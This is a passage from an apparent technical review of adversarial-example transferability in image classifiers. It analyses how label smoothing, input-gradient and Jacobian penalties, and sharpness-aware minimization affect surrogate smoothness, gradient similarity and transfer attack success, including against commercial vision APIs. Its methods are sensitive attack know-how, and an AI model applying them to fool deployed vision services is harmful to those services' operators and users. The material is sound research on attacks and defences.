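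| Attack | Accuracy left, label smoothing | Accuracy left, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.2% | 51.1% |
| PGD with 18 restarts, aimed at different wrong classes | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| Automatic step sizes (one part of AutoAttack) | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| PGD with 20 restarts from varied starting points | 0.2% | 49.1% |

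Without label smoothing, the same architecture had an accuracy of 0% under PGD. The smoothed network's apparent robustness disappeared under better attacks, while the adversarially trained network's barely changed. Each PGD attack could travel the same total distance, so using more steps made each step smaller. On a smooth loss, smaller steps should help or make little difference, but going from 10 steps to 20 made the attack on the label-smoothed network weaker. Fu and colleagues suggest that larger steps help the attack escape misleading local directions. PGD examples made on a standard network reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to 8.2%, fooling it far more often than PGD examples made on the smoothed network itself.

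This is strong evidence that heavy label smoothing can mask gradients, but weaker evidence about the surrogates in the transfer experiments. Fu and colleagues saw a marked effect on PGD only when the correct class lost more than about 27% of its probability. The weakest smoothing that Zhang and colleagues used takes away 10%, and it cut transfer to the ResNet50 by 32 points. The strongest takes away 50%, and transfer was no worse. If failed attacks on the surrogate caused most of the drop in transfer, transfer should have fallen further as smoothing passed the threshold. However, the two studies used different architectures, so the threshold may differ too.

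PGD's success rate on each label-smoothed surrogate would be the most direct check on whether failed attacks explain the worse transfer. Zhang and colleagues report only how this rate correlates with transfer across all the training tricks, and the correlation never exceeds 0.2. That suggests failed attacks do not explain most differences in transfer between surrogates, but a correlation across all the tricks could miss a problem with a single one, such as label smoothing.

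### PGD against AutoAttack

AutoAttack gives an indirect check, because misleading gradients affect it less. The table gives transfer success rates at 8/255.

| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10, ResNet50: PGD | CIFAR-10, ResNet50: AutoAttack | ImageNette, DenseNet121: PGD | ImageNette, DenseNet121: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9% | 62.9% | 42.7% | 41.0% |
| Label smoothing, weakest | 47.5% | 54.3% | 14.7% | 14.2% |
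| Label smoothing, strongest | 50.7% | 51.1% | 10.2% | 9.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the drop from standard training to the weakest smoothing is 32 points under PGD but 9 under AutoAttack, so most of the loss under PGD depends on the attack. The 9-point drop is uncertain for this target because the AutoAttack figures have error bars of 8 and 9 points, although the other three targets also show drops, of 5 to 11 points.

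Masking accounts for only part of that change. The gap narrows by 24 points, 17 because the standard surrogate does worse under AutoAttack and only 7 because the label-smoothed surrogate does better. Those 7 points may understate the masking, since AutoAttack's examples seem to transfer less well on CIFAR-10 in general. Still, an attacker who picked the better attack for each surrogate would succeed 79.9% of the time with the standard one and 54.3% with the label-smoothed one. Masking should be worst with the strongest smoothing, but switching to AutoAttack there gained almost nothing at 8/255, though it gained 7 points at 16/255.

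The PGD results on CIFAR-10 are thus poor evidence for the two-factor account, which assumes that the attack works on the surrogate. The AutoAttack results fit the account better. Label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix all leave similarity very low, but only label smoothing makes the surrogate smoother, so its examples should transfer best, and under AutoAttack they did. At the strongest settings, label smoothing reached 51.1% against the ResNet50, compared with 33.8% for Mixup and 21.9% for CutMix. At the weakest settings, the figures were 54.3%, 48.5% and 39.6%. Under PGD, weak label smoothing had done worse than weak Mixup.

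On ImageNette the choice of attack makes almost no difference, so there is no sign that gradient masking caused the drop in transfer. Perhaps the larger images give PGD enough room to fool the surrogate despite poor directions. Without evidence of masking, lower gradient similarity is the most likely cause. But label smoothing transferred worse than Mixup here (14.2% against 23.6% for the weakest settings under AutoAttack), even though it steadily improved smoothness. Smoothness and similarity can explain this only if label smoothing reduced similarity more than Mixup did, or if much of its measured smoothness did not help transfer.

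### Soft labels from a teacher

Soft labels don't have to assign the same probability to every wrong class. Label smoothing does, as if cats resembled trucks as much as they resemble dogs, and it gives every cat picture the same label. A trained network might instead give one cat picture 90% for "cat", 8% for "dog" and almost nothing for "truck", and give another cat picture a higher probability for "deer". Both kinds of label can give "cat" the same probability, but the network's labels also contain information about the particular picture.

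In *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, Yang, Xiao and Yu trained surrogates on labels of this second kind, produced by a teacher network. On CIFAR-10, these labels improved transfer substantially only with CutMix, because the teacher was almost certain about nearly all the unaltered training pictures, so its labels for them were close to ordinary ones.

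ImageNet has many similar classes, such as its breeds of dog, so a teacher's labels are informative there even for unaltered pictures. Yang, Xiao and Yu varied only the labels, training surrogates on blends of the teacher's labels and ordinary ones. Transfer improved as the teacher's share grew and was best with no ordinary labels. In face verification, where a network judges whether two photographs show the same person, teacher labels without mixing raised the success rate of one attack on the ArcFace model from 77.4% to 84.2%.

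They also compared different labels for the same kind of altered image. The attack took ten steps within a perturbation limit of 16/255, using momentum and random changes to the image. The table shows the success rates of ResNet18 surrogates, averaged over three ordinary ImageNet targets and six defended ones.

| Training pictures | Labels | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Ordinary | 60.4% |
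| Cutout | Ordinary | 58.4% |
| Mixup | Blended in proportion | 53.5% |
| CutMix | Blended by area | 52.0% |
| CutMix | From the teacher | 78.3% |

The two CutMix surrogates trained on the same kind of image, but the teacher's labels raised transfer by 26 points. The gain over ordinary training also shows that the benefit seen with a single-step attack on CIFAR-10 extends to stronger attacks.

Teachers can also pass on other useful properties. When the teacher was a slightly robust ResNet18, adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1, targeted attacks made with the new surrogate succeeded more often than those made with its teacher. Against an Inception-v3, the success rate rose from 46.2% to 63.1%.

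These results show that altered labels don't always harm transfer. They are weaker evidence against the distribution-shift hypothesis, which doesn't specify how to measure a shift in labels. A teacher's labels may count as a small shift, since they come from a network that learned from the original data. A surrogate that imitates such a network could have similar gradients, whereas training on uniform labels makes it ignore resemblances that standard networks learn. Yang, Xiao and Yu did not measure gradient similarity or smoothness, so either factor could explain the gain.

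If uniform labels hurt transfer by erasing differences between the wrong classes, targeted attacks should suffer most, because they have to reach one particular class. The evidence for this is weak. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the weakest label smoothing cut targeted success against the ResNet50 from 39.4% to 9.9%, a steeper fall than for untargeted attacks. But weak CutMix, which had nearly the same untargeted success rate, cut targeted success almost as much, to 10.7%. A better test would shuffle the teacher's probabilities among the wrong classes for each image, which would keep the labels just as soft but remove their information about which classes the image resembles. If transfer then fell to the level of label smoothing, the loss of that information would explain the damage.

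## Penalizing input gradients: smoothness without changing the data

Label smoothing makes surrogates smoother, but it also changes what they learn about each picture, so it cannot isolate the effect of smoothness. Penalizing input gradients comes closer to doing so because it leaves the training pictures and labels unchanged. It adds a term to the loss that discourages the network from reacting strongly to small changes in a picture. Under the distribution-shift hypothesis, there is no reason for such a surrogate to lose gradient similarity. If it becomes smoother and keeps its gradient similarity, the two-factor account predicts better transfer.

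### The two penalties

The input-gradient penalty adds the length of the loss gradient at each training picture to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{input}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(x_i,y_i)+w\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x_i,y_i)\|\Big],$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each training step needs two backward passes through the network, one to compute the gradient with respect to the picture and another to find how each weight affects that gradient's length. Drucker and Le Cun introduced the idea in 1992 as "double backpropagation".

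The Jacobian penalty acts one stage earlier, on the raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_m$ that the network gives the classes. The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how fast each score changes with each pixel value. On CIFAR-10 it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. The penalty uses its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries:

$$L_{\text{Jacobian}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(x_i,y_i)+w\,\|J(x_i)\|_F\Big].$$

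Early evidence that such penalties help attackers came from research on defence. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained small convolutional networks on three datasets of digits and letters, penalizing the squared length of the loss gradient. The penalized networks resisted adversarial examples made on other networks. But examples made on the penalized networks fooled all the others about as well as they fooled the penalized networks, and Ross and Doshi-Velez suggested that the penalty might also be useful for attacks. Their transfer tests used only single-step attacks, which are a weaker test of smoothness than PGD.

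### Why the penalties should lower curvature

Penalizing curvature directly would require second derivatives, which are expensive to compute during training. Zhang and colleagues argue that a short gradient implies low curvature:

$$\lambda_{\max}(\nabla_x^2\ell)\;\le\;\|\nabla_x^2\ell\|_F\;\approx\;\|\nabla_x\ell\,\nabla_x\ell^{\top}\|_F\;=\;\|\nabla_x\ell\|^2.$$

The first step always holds, because no eigenvalue of a matrix exceeds its Frobenius norm. The second step is the weak one, because it replaces the matrix of second derivatives with products of first derivatives. In a network with piecewise linear scores, this replacement is exact if the products are averaged over all labels, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities. Using only the correct label can give a very different answer.

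The two-class case shows how far the approximation can be from the true curvature. Let $s$ be the probability of the correct class and $M$ its lead in raw score. The gradient has length $(1-s)\|\nabla_x M\|$, so the approximation puts the curvature at $(1-s)^2\|\nabla_x M\|^2$. The true value is $s(1-s)\|\nabla_x M\|^2$. They are equal at $s=0.5$, when the network is undecided. At $s=0.999$, the true curvature is 999 times the approximation, and trained networks are confident about most of their training pictures.

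A network could also shorten its gradient without becoming a better surrogate. Suppose its lead is 7, which makes it 99.9% sure, and training doubles all its scores. The loss gradient becomes about 550 times shorter and the largest eigenvalue about 270 times smaller, but the gradient's direction at each input doesn't change, so PGD follows the same path. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw an extreme version of this in defensive distillation, a different defence. On two of their datasets, the gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and the attack often left the picture unchanged.

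The Jacobian penalty closes this loophole, since doubling the scores doubles the penalty. It also has a firmer link to curvature. At almost every picture, a network with ReLU units satisfies

$$\lambda_{\max}(\nabla_x^2\ell)\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\|J\|_F^2,$$

with no approximation. The reason is that all its curvature there comes from turning scores into probabilities, a step whose own curvature never exceeds one half.

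Zhang and colleagues connect the two penalties by proving that the loss gradient shrinks to zero when the Jacobian does. The formula for the loss gradient from the section on label smoothing gives a more precise version:

$$\|\nabla_x\ell\|\;\le\;\sqrt2\,(1-s_y)\,\|J\|_F.$$

A short loss gradient does not guarantee flat scores, because a network that assigns 99.9% probability to the correct class can have a loss gradient at least 700 times shorter than its Jacobian.

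On handwritten digits, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that networks trained with the input-gradient penalty kept small but nonzero probabilities for the wrong classes, and that the gradients of those log-probabilities were shorter and less variable than in the other networks. Doubling the scores would have pushed those probabilities closer to zero and made the gradients longer and more variable, so in practice the penalty does not seem to work mainly by making networks over-confident.

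### Smoothness, similarity and transfer

Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with five strengths of each penalty, all mild enough to keep test accuracy above 90%. Stronger penalties generally gave smoother surrogates. Of the methods compared, the two input penalties produced the lowest curvature, with little variation between random seeds.

For a ResNet18 surrogate and a standard VGG16 target on CIFAR-10, gradient similarity was 0.141 after standard training, 0.139 with the input-gradient penalty and 0.185 with the Jacobian penalty. The input-gradient penalty better isolates the effect of smoothness because it barely changed similarity to this target, while the Jacobian penalty increased both smoothness and similarity.

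The table gives success rates for untargeted PGD attacks.

| Dataset and target | Perturbation budget | Standard training | Input-gradient penalty | Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4/255 | 42.3% | 55.6% | 65.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 8/255 | 71.4% | 93.2% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 16/255 | 90.6% | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 4/255 | 70.7% | 63.7% | 84.1% |
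| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 8/255 | 93.0% | 96.9% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 16/255 | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| ImageNette, DenseNet121 | 4/255 | 17.5% | 31.7% | 37.3% |
| ImageNette, DenseNet121 | 8/255 | 42.7% | 85.6% | 87.0% |
| ImageNette, DenseNet121 | 16/255 | 81.4% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The input-gradient penalty raised attack success against the VGG16 by 22 points at 8/255, with almost no change in gradient similarity. This is the study's best single piece of evidence that smoothness itself helps. Accuracy can't explain the gain, because the penalized surrogate was less accurate than the standard one (92.8% against 94.4%).

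The penalties also help when AutoAttack replaces PGD. Success against the ImageNette DenseNet121 at 8/255 rose from 41.0% to 82.7% with the input-gradient penalty and to 88.2% with the Jacobian penalty. On Alibaba Cloud's commercial service, the success rate at the same budget was 18.6% with the standard surrogate and about 48% with each of the penalized ones.

The results for the input-gradient penalty on ImageNette varied a lot between seeds, with error bars of 9 to 16 points at 8/255, but the gains over standard training were 34 to 47 points. A more serious concern is that the main comparison includes only one strength of each penalty but both the weakest and the strongest setting of every augmentation. If Zhang and colleagues chose the strengths that transferred best, the comparison favors the penalties, though hardly by enough to explain gains this large.

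The difference between the two penalties also fits the account. On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian penalty did better against all four targets at 4/255, but the input-gradient penalty did better against three at 8/255 and all four at 16/255. Higher similarity would help the Jacobian surrogate most when the attack stays close to the clean image, and the input-gradient surrogate, if it is smoother, should catch up as the attack moves farther. The pattern was weaker for targeted attacks. The Jacobian penalty's lead narrowed as the budget grew, but it still did better against three of the four targets at 16/255.

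It is unclear why the Jacobian penalty raised similarity and the input-gradient penalty did not. Perhaps the Jacobian penalty was mild enough to remove mainly small fluctuations specific to one network, much as Wu and colleagues improved alignment by averaging gradients over noise. A stronger penalty might also suppress patterns that standard networks share. Comparing similarity across all five strengths of each penalty would test this explanation.

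### A smoother surrogate that did worse at 4/255

The input-gradient penalty did not always help. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, it lowered success against the DenseNet121 from 70.7% to 63.7%, a drop larger than the error bars of about 2 points on each figure. At 8/255, it raised success from 93.0% to 96.9%. The standard surrogate was already close to the maximum there, so this gain cut the share of failed attacks from 7.0% to 3.1%. The penalty had the same mixed effect on targeted attacks, lowering success from 34.9% to 28.8% at 4/255 and raising it from 68.8% to 75.2% at 8/255.

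The two-factor account can explain such a reversal if the penalty made the surrogate smoother but less similar to this target. In the toy example from the first section, the target's loss rises by exactly $u$. Suppose one surrogate's loss rises by $u+0.1v+v^2$, so that its gradient has a cosine of 0.995 with the target's at the clean point and its curvature is 2. Suppose the other's rises by $0.8u+0.6v$, which lowers the cosine to 0.8 but gives no curvature. The table shows the target's loss once the attack has settled.

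| Distance the attack may move | Rise in target's loss, curved surrogate | Rise in target's loss, flat surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

With the curved surrogate, useful movement levels off near 0.5, the surrogate's slope along $u$ divided by its curvature. Any extra budget goes into $v$. The flat surrogate wastes part of every step, but the wasted share does not grow with distance, so a larger budget keeps helping.

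Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation in words. They offered it after seeing that, at larger budgets, transfer correlated more strongly with smoothness and less strongly with similarity. The Taylor expansion in their theorem also supports it, so it does not rest on those correlations alone. But they did not use it to predict the reversal, and it does not imply that the reversal would happen between 4/255 and 8/255, or only with the DenseNet121 as the target.

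The explanation also requires the penalized surrogate's similarity to the DenseNet121 to fall, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that similarity. They do report its similarity to the VGG16, which barely changed.

It is at least as plausible that the reversal happened because the penalized surrogate itself resisted many attacks as small as 4/255. Ross and Doshi-Velez studied the input-gradient penalty as a defence, and an example that does not fool the surrogate is less likely to fool the target, whatever their gradients look like. This would limit success to a similar rate against every target, which fits the figures. At 4/255, the standard surrogate's success rates ranged from 42.3% to 70.7% across the four targets, while the penalized surrogate's ranged only from 55.6% to 63.7%. The limit would reduce success most on the easiest target, DenseNet121, and would rise at 8/255 as more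 attacks fooled the surrogate. PGD's success rate on the surrogate itself would show whether this happened. If it did, the reversal is outside the scope of the two-factor account, which covers only attacks that work on the surrogate.

### Do more strongly regularized surrogates transfer better?

Demontis and colleagues found that more strongly regularized surrogates transfer better on average. Input penalties fit this pattern when compared with standard training. Zhang and colleagues ran targeted and untargeted attacks against four targets at three perturbation budgets on each dataset, for a total of 48 comparisons. The Jacobian surrogates had a higher success rate than the standard ones in all 48, and the input-gradient surrogates did in 46. Both exceptions were attacks on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet121 at 4/255.

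The claim fails as a rule for ranking different kinds of training. Sharpness-aware minimization smooths the surrogate less than either input penalty, yet it usually transfers better than both on CIFAR-10 and worse than both on ImageNette. Zhang and colleagues say this partly conflicts with the findings of Demontis and colleagues, but the conflict is milder than it sounds because the older study compared simple and complex versions of the same type of classifier. Adversarial training is a better counterexample because transfer falls once the training budget is large, even though only the strength of the method changes.

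The main comparison doesn't show whether transfer would also rise and then fall as the input penalties get stronger, because it includes only one strength of each and its accuracy limit ruled out very strong ones. The penalties don't change the data, so if distribution shift causes the fall in adversarial training, transfer should fall less as the penalties get stronger. If transfer falls because the surrogate stops using fragile patterns or becomes too hard to fool, strong penalties should reduce it too. Measuring transfer at increasing penalty strengths, until accuracy begins to drop, would therefore also help explain why heavy adversarial training reduces transfer.

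More recent work has changed the target's regularization instead. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) varied four ordinary training settings, including the learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at every step. They attacked each CIFAR-10 target at 8/255 with adversarial examples made on ten surrogates of various architectures, all trained with default settings.

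Weaker regularization made targets harder to fool. With the default learning rate of 0.1, a single ResNet18 classified almost none of the altered pictures correctly. At 0.0001 it classified 48% correctly, but its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 95% to 83%. Reducing weight decay had a smaller effect. Targets trained on the full dataset, whether single models or voting ensembles, classified at most about 27% of the altered pictures correctly.

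Zimmer and Karame also measured both factors as they lowered the learning rate. The target's curvature rose, and its median gradient similarity to a surrogate trained at the default rate fell from about 0.25 to almost zero. Since both changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Their theoretical argument does not separate them either. They extend the upper bound from *TRS* and conclude that a rougher target lowers the bound, but in their formula greater curvature raises it and only the loss of similarity lowers it.

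Given these measurements, the two-factor account predicts that adversarial examples made on a network trained at a very low learning rate would transfer badly to ordinary targets. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so the network's gradients would be just as poorly aligned if it were the surrogate instead of the target, and the network would also be rough. Zimmer and Karame did not test this prediction, because all their surrogates kept the default settings.

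## Sharpness-aware minimization: improving both factors at once

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) limits how strongly the training loss reacts to changes in the network's weights, whereas the input penalties limit how strongly the network reacts to changes in a picture. Foret and colleagues introduced SAM in 2020 to make classifiers more accurate, and Zhang and colleagues found that it also makes them better surrogates. SAM surrogates beat standard ones in all 48 of the comparisons used for the input penalties. They were also smoother, and on CIFAR-10 their gradients aligned better with those of a standard VGG16.

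### Two ways to flatten the loss in the weights

Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss over a batch of training pictures when the network has weights $\theta$. Ordinary training computes the gradient at the current weights and takes a step downhill. SAM first takes a trial step uphill, of fixed length $\rho$:

$$\theta'=\theta+\rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta)}{\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|}.$$

It computes a second gradient at $\theta'$, returns to $\theta$, and uses that second gradient for the downhill step:

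$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta'),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each update therefore costs two gradient computations instead of one. The effect is to lower, approximately, the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights.

Suppose a network has a single weight and its loss has two valleys. One is narrow, with a loss of $50t^2$ at a distance $t$ from its lowest point. The other is wide but slightly higher, with a loss of $0.1+0.5t^2$. Ordinary training minimizes the loss itself, which is lowest in the narrow valley, where it reaches 0. SAM minimizes the worst nearby loss. With $\rho=0.1$, that is 0.5 at the bottom of the narrow valley and 0.105 at the bottom of the wide one, so the wide valley is the better solution under SAM. Researchers call such wide valleys flat minima.

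The simpler method adds a penalty on the weight gradient:

$$L(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\nabla_\theta L(\theta)\|^2.$$

The two methods are closely related. To first order, SAM adds a penalty of $\rho\,\|\nabla_\theta L\|$, while the other penalizes the squared norm. As the gradient norm shrinks during training, the effect of the squared penalty weakens, but SAM's stays constant. At the strengths used in the main CIFAR-10 comparison ($\rho=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.05$), SAM has the stronger effect once the gradient norm falls below 2.

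This may be why the weight-gradient penalty did much worse. Against the ImageNette DenseNet121 at 8/255, the penalty raised untargeted success from 42.7% to 51.1%, while SAM raised it to 72.8%. In targeted attacks on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet121 at the same budget, the penalty lowered success from 68.8% to 55.0% (with an error bar of 15 points), while SAM raised it to 94.0%.

### From flat weights to smooth inputs

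SAM never looks at how the loss changes with the picture, so any smoothing there is a side effect. A simple network shows how it can arise. Suppose the first layer multiplies the picture $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, and the later layers see only the product $Wx$. Changing the picture slightly changes this product, but a small change to $W$ could have changed it in exactly the same way. If the loss hardly reacts to small changes in the weights, it should hardly react to small changes in the picture either. For a single picture, the two curvatures satisfy

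$$\lambda_{\max}(\nabla_x^2\ell)\;\le\;\frac{\|W\|^2}{\|x\|^2}\;\lambda_{\max}(\nabla_\theta^2\ell),$$

where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a picture. Zhang and colleagues cite a more general result by Dherin and colleagues (2022), who proved that pressure on the gradients in the weights carries over to the gradients in the input.

Two things weaken the link in practice. The surrogates are convolutional networks, which apply the same first-layer weights at every position in an image, so effects from different positions can cancel. SAM also flattens the loss averaged over a batch of 128 images. If the weight gradients for two images point in opposite directions, they can average to zero even though the loss on each image is steep.

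The measurements are consistent with this weaker link. SAM and the weight-gradient penalty generally made surrogates smoother than standard training did, but much less smooth than the input penalties did, especially on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues describe this effect on smoothness as marginal and unstable.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a much stronger link, a correlation of 0.93 between the lengths of the input gradient and the weight gradient, both measured on each picture. But the correlation is across pictures rather than training methods. Both gradients shrink when the network is confident and right about a picture and grow when it is wrong, so they would rise and fall together even if flattening the loss with respect to the weights did nothing for smoothness.

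### Less smooth, but often better

On CIFAR-10, SAM beat the input-gradient penalty in 10 of 12 untargeted comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. It also won all 12 targeted comparisons. If smoothness alone decided transfer, SAM should have lost. On ImageNette, however, the input-gradient penalty won 11 of the 12 untargeted comparisons.

Gradient similarity could explain the CIFAR-10 results. SAM raised the surrogate's gradient similarity to the standard VGG16 from 0.141 to 0.196, whereas the input-gradient penalty left it at 0.139. By the linear approximation that Demontis and colleagues used, a short attack from the SAM surrogate should raise the target's loss about 40% more than one from the penalized surrogate. SAM's lead was also largest for the smallest perturbations, where gradient direction should matter most under this explanation. It was 9 to 25 points at 4/255, 1 to 3 points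 at 8/255 and practically zero at 16/255. The last figure is weak evidence, since attacks from both surrogates almost always succeeded at that size. The lead at 4/255 may also be partly due to the penalized surrogate resisting such small attacks.

On ImageNette, attacks can move a picture farther, so greater smoothness should matter more. At 8/255, the input-gradient penalty reached 65.2% against the MobileNetV2, while SAM reached only 42.3%. This fits the account, but the two methods may not have been applied at equal strength. For SAM, the ImageNette comparison used the smallest of the five values of $\rho$ that Zhang and colleagues tried, while the CIFAR-10 comparison used the middle one.

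The comparison with the Jacobian penalty is harder to explain. The Jacobian surrogate's similarity to the VGG16 was 0.185, almost the same as SAM's, and input penalties generally gave smoother surrogates, so it should have gained on SAM as the perturbation budget grew. But in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it went from beating SAM against three of the four targets at 4/255 to losing against all four at 16/255. The Jacobian penalty in this comparison was the second weakest of five, so this surrogate may not have been much smoother than the SAM one. If it was much smoother, the eigenvalue at clean images did not capture something that helped SAM.

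### Does one SAM model act like many?

SAM's update doesn't use other networks, so it is not obvious why a SAM model's gradients should align better with theirs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a SAM model behaves like an average over many models, though they call this idea "merely intuitive and speculative". They connect Li and colleagues' (2023) finding that attacking many networks drawn from a Bayesian distribution over plausible weights improves transfer with Möllenhoff and Khan's (2023) mathematical result that SAM approximates a Bayesian training objective.

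A rough calculation shows how much averaging the idea would need. Suppose each ordinary network's gradient has length 1 and consists of a part common to all networks and a private part, with all the private parts perpendicular to one another and to the common part. If two networks have a cosine of 0.141, the average gradient of $k$ networks has a cosine of

$$\frac{0.141}{\sqrt{0.141+0.859/k}}$$

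with the gradient of another network. This gives 0.187 for two networks and 0.216 for three. SAM's 0.196 lies between them, so the SAM surrogate would have to do the work of two or three independent networks.

That is a modest amount, but SAM covers only weights very close to the current ones. Networks that close together probably share most of their private gradient components, so averaging would cancel little. There is also some evidence against the simplest version of the idea. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) tested surrogates made by averaging the weights from the last quarter of an ordinary training run. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, this raised average attack success against ten targets from 56.1% to only 60.3%, while a strong form of SAM reached 85.5%. Averaging weights isn't the same as averaging gradients, though. A more direct test would add random noise to a standard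 surrogate's weights many times, average the resulting input gradients, and check whether this raises their similarity to a target's gradients as much as SAM does.

### What "trade-off" can mean

Zhang and colleagues describe transfer as depending on a trade-off between smoothness and similarity. This trade-off doesn't always hold, since SAM and the Jacobian penalty both improved smoothness and similarity together. Mixup and CutMix mostly worsened both on CIFAR-10. Smoothness and similarity moved in opposite directions with label smoothing, and with adversarial training as the training budget grew.

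The trade-off therefore occurs with particular tricks. There might still be a limit beyond which a very smooth and well-aligned surrogate can improve in one respect only by getting worse in the other, but nobody has shown where it lies. An attacker might benefit from combining a trick that raises similarity with one that raises smoothness.

### Combining SAM with the input penalties

Zhang and colleagues used this reasoning to design two new surrogates, each trained with both SAM and one of the input penalties. This is the account's only prediction made in advance, since they chose the combinations for their expected effect on smoothness and gradient similarity and then tested them.

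An attacker can't measure gradient similarity to an unknown target, so Zhang and colleagues compared surrogates of the same architecture with one another. SAM surrogates aligned better than standard ones with surrogates from every kind of training. They argued that this should extend to other architectures because angles obey the triangle inequality. That argument is weak because the angles are so wide. If a surrogate's gradient is 80 degrees from a second network's, and the second network's is 80 degrees from the target's, the surrogate's and the target's can be anywhere from 0 to 160 degrees apart. The measurements against the VGG16 are better evidence for choosing SAM.

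The table gives success rates for untargeted PGD attacks. "Input" is the input-gradient penalty.

| Dataset, target and budget | Standard | Input | Jacobian | SAM | SAM + input | SAM + Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50, 4/255 | 54.3% | 62.3% | 74.2% | 76.1% | 64.7% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121, 4/255 | 70.7% | 63.7% | 84.1% | 88.5% | 65.4% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16, 8/255 | 71.4% | 93.2% | 91.3% | 94.1% | 95.5% | 96.6% |
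| ImageNette, DenseNet121, 8/255 | 42.7% | 85.6% | 87.0% | 72.8% | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| ImageNette, MobileNetV2, 8/255 | 18.3% | 65.2% | 67.6% | 42.3% | 78.5% | 73.1% |

SAM with the Jacobian penalty matched or beat each method alone in all 48 comparisons, and it had the highest similarity to the VGG16 of any surrogate, at 0.219. The choice of surrogate also mattered more than adding momentum, a common improvement to the attack. Against the CIFAR-10 ResNet50 at 4/255, the combined surrogate reached 83.1% with plain PGD, compared with 58.4% for a standard surrogate with momentum.

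SAM with the input-gradient penalty was less consistent. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, it did worse than SAM alone against all four targets, and worse than standard training against the DenseNet121. At 8/255 it beat SAM against two targets, and at 16/255 it beat SAM against three and tied on the fourth. Its similarity to the VGG16 was 0.153, so the penalty had removed most of SAM's gain in similarity. As with the input-gradient penalty alone, lower similarity and greater smoothness could explain this pattern, but so could resistance to small attacks.

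The combinations also had mixed results on commercial services. In untargeted attacks on three services at two perturbation budgets, adding SAM to the input-gradient penalty raised the success rate in all six comparisons, for example from 86.0% to 93.4% on Alibaba Cloud at 16/255. Adding it to the Jacobian penalty lowered the rate in four of the six, including a drop from 22.6% to 16.2% on Amazon's service at 16/255.

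The prediction was not a very strong test of the account, because anyone who knew that SAM and the input penalties each helped might have guessed that combining them would help more. The failure of SAM with the input-gradient penalty at 4/255 is more distinctive, because the account can explain why two helpful tricks did worse together than one of them did alone, but Zhang and colleagues did not predict it.

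### Fine-tuning away the advantage

If SAM finds weights that are especially good for transfer, further ordinary training should make transfer worse. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the attack from *LGV* (2022), which trains a surrogate further at a high learning rate and attacks several versions of it together (see the section on adversarial training).

Attacking several networks together normally helps, and it did for the standard surrogate, whose success rate in targeted attacks on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet121 at 4/255 rose from 36.4% to 53.4%. The SAM surrogate's rate fell from 55.8% to 51.3%. The gap between the two surrogates shrank from 19 points to about 2, as if the extra training had removed most of the difference. Untargeted attacks from the SAM surrogate also got worse, with success against the VGG16 at 4/255 falling from 65.0% to 57.2%.

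When Zhang and colleagues continued training with SAM at the same high learning rate, success against the VGG16 rose to 69.5%, so the learning rate was not the cause of the damage. This is good evidence that SAM's training objective keeps the surrogate in a favourable region, but it doesn't show which factor, smoothness or gradient similarity, the ordinary training damaged.

### Vision transformers

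Earlier studies had found that vision transformers make poor surrogates for attacking convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the cause was how transformers are usually trained, which is to pretrain them on a very large dataset and then fine-tune them on ImageNet with Mixup and random distortions. They took two transformers trained this way and versions trained from scratch with SAM, and compared how well each worked as a surrogate for attacking six convolutional networks with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

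For the ViT-B/16, the attack success rate rose from 23.8% to 48.4% against one target and from 37.6% to 69.9% against a DenseNet121. The SAM versions did better in every comparison, including those with a stronger attack that used momentum and random changes to the image, though the smallest gain was half a percentage point.

The SAM versions were less accurate than the usual ones (80.2% against 84.5% for the ViT-B/16), so greater accuracy can't explain their advantage. But the two versions also differ in pre-training and augmentation. The account predicts that removing heavy augmentation would help even without SAM, and pre-training on other images may have made the usual versions' gradients less similar to those of ImageNet models. The comparison supports the view that standard training makes vision transformers worse surrogates than they could be. Isolating SAM's effect would require training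 the same transformer from scratch without SAM.

### Flat minima as the cause

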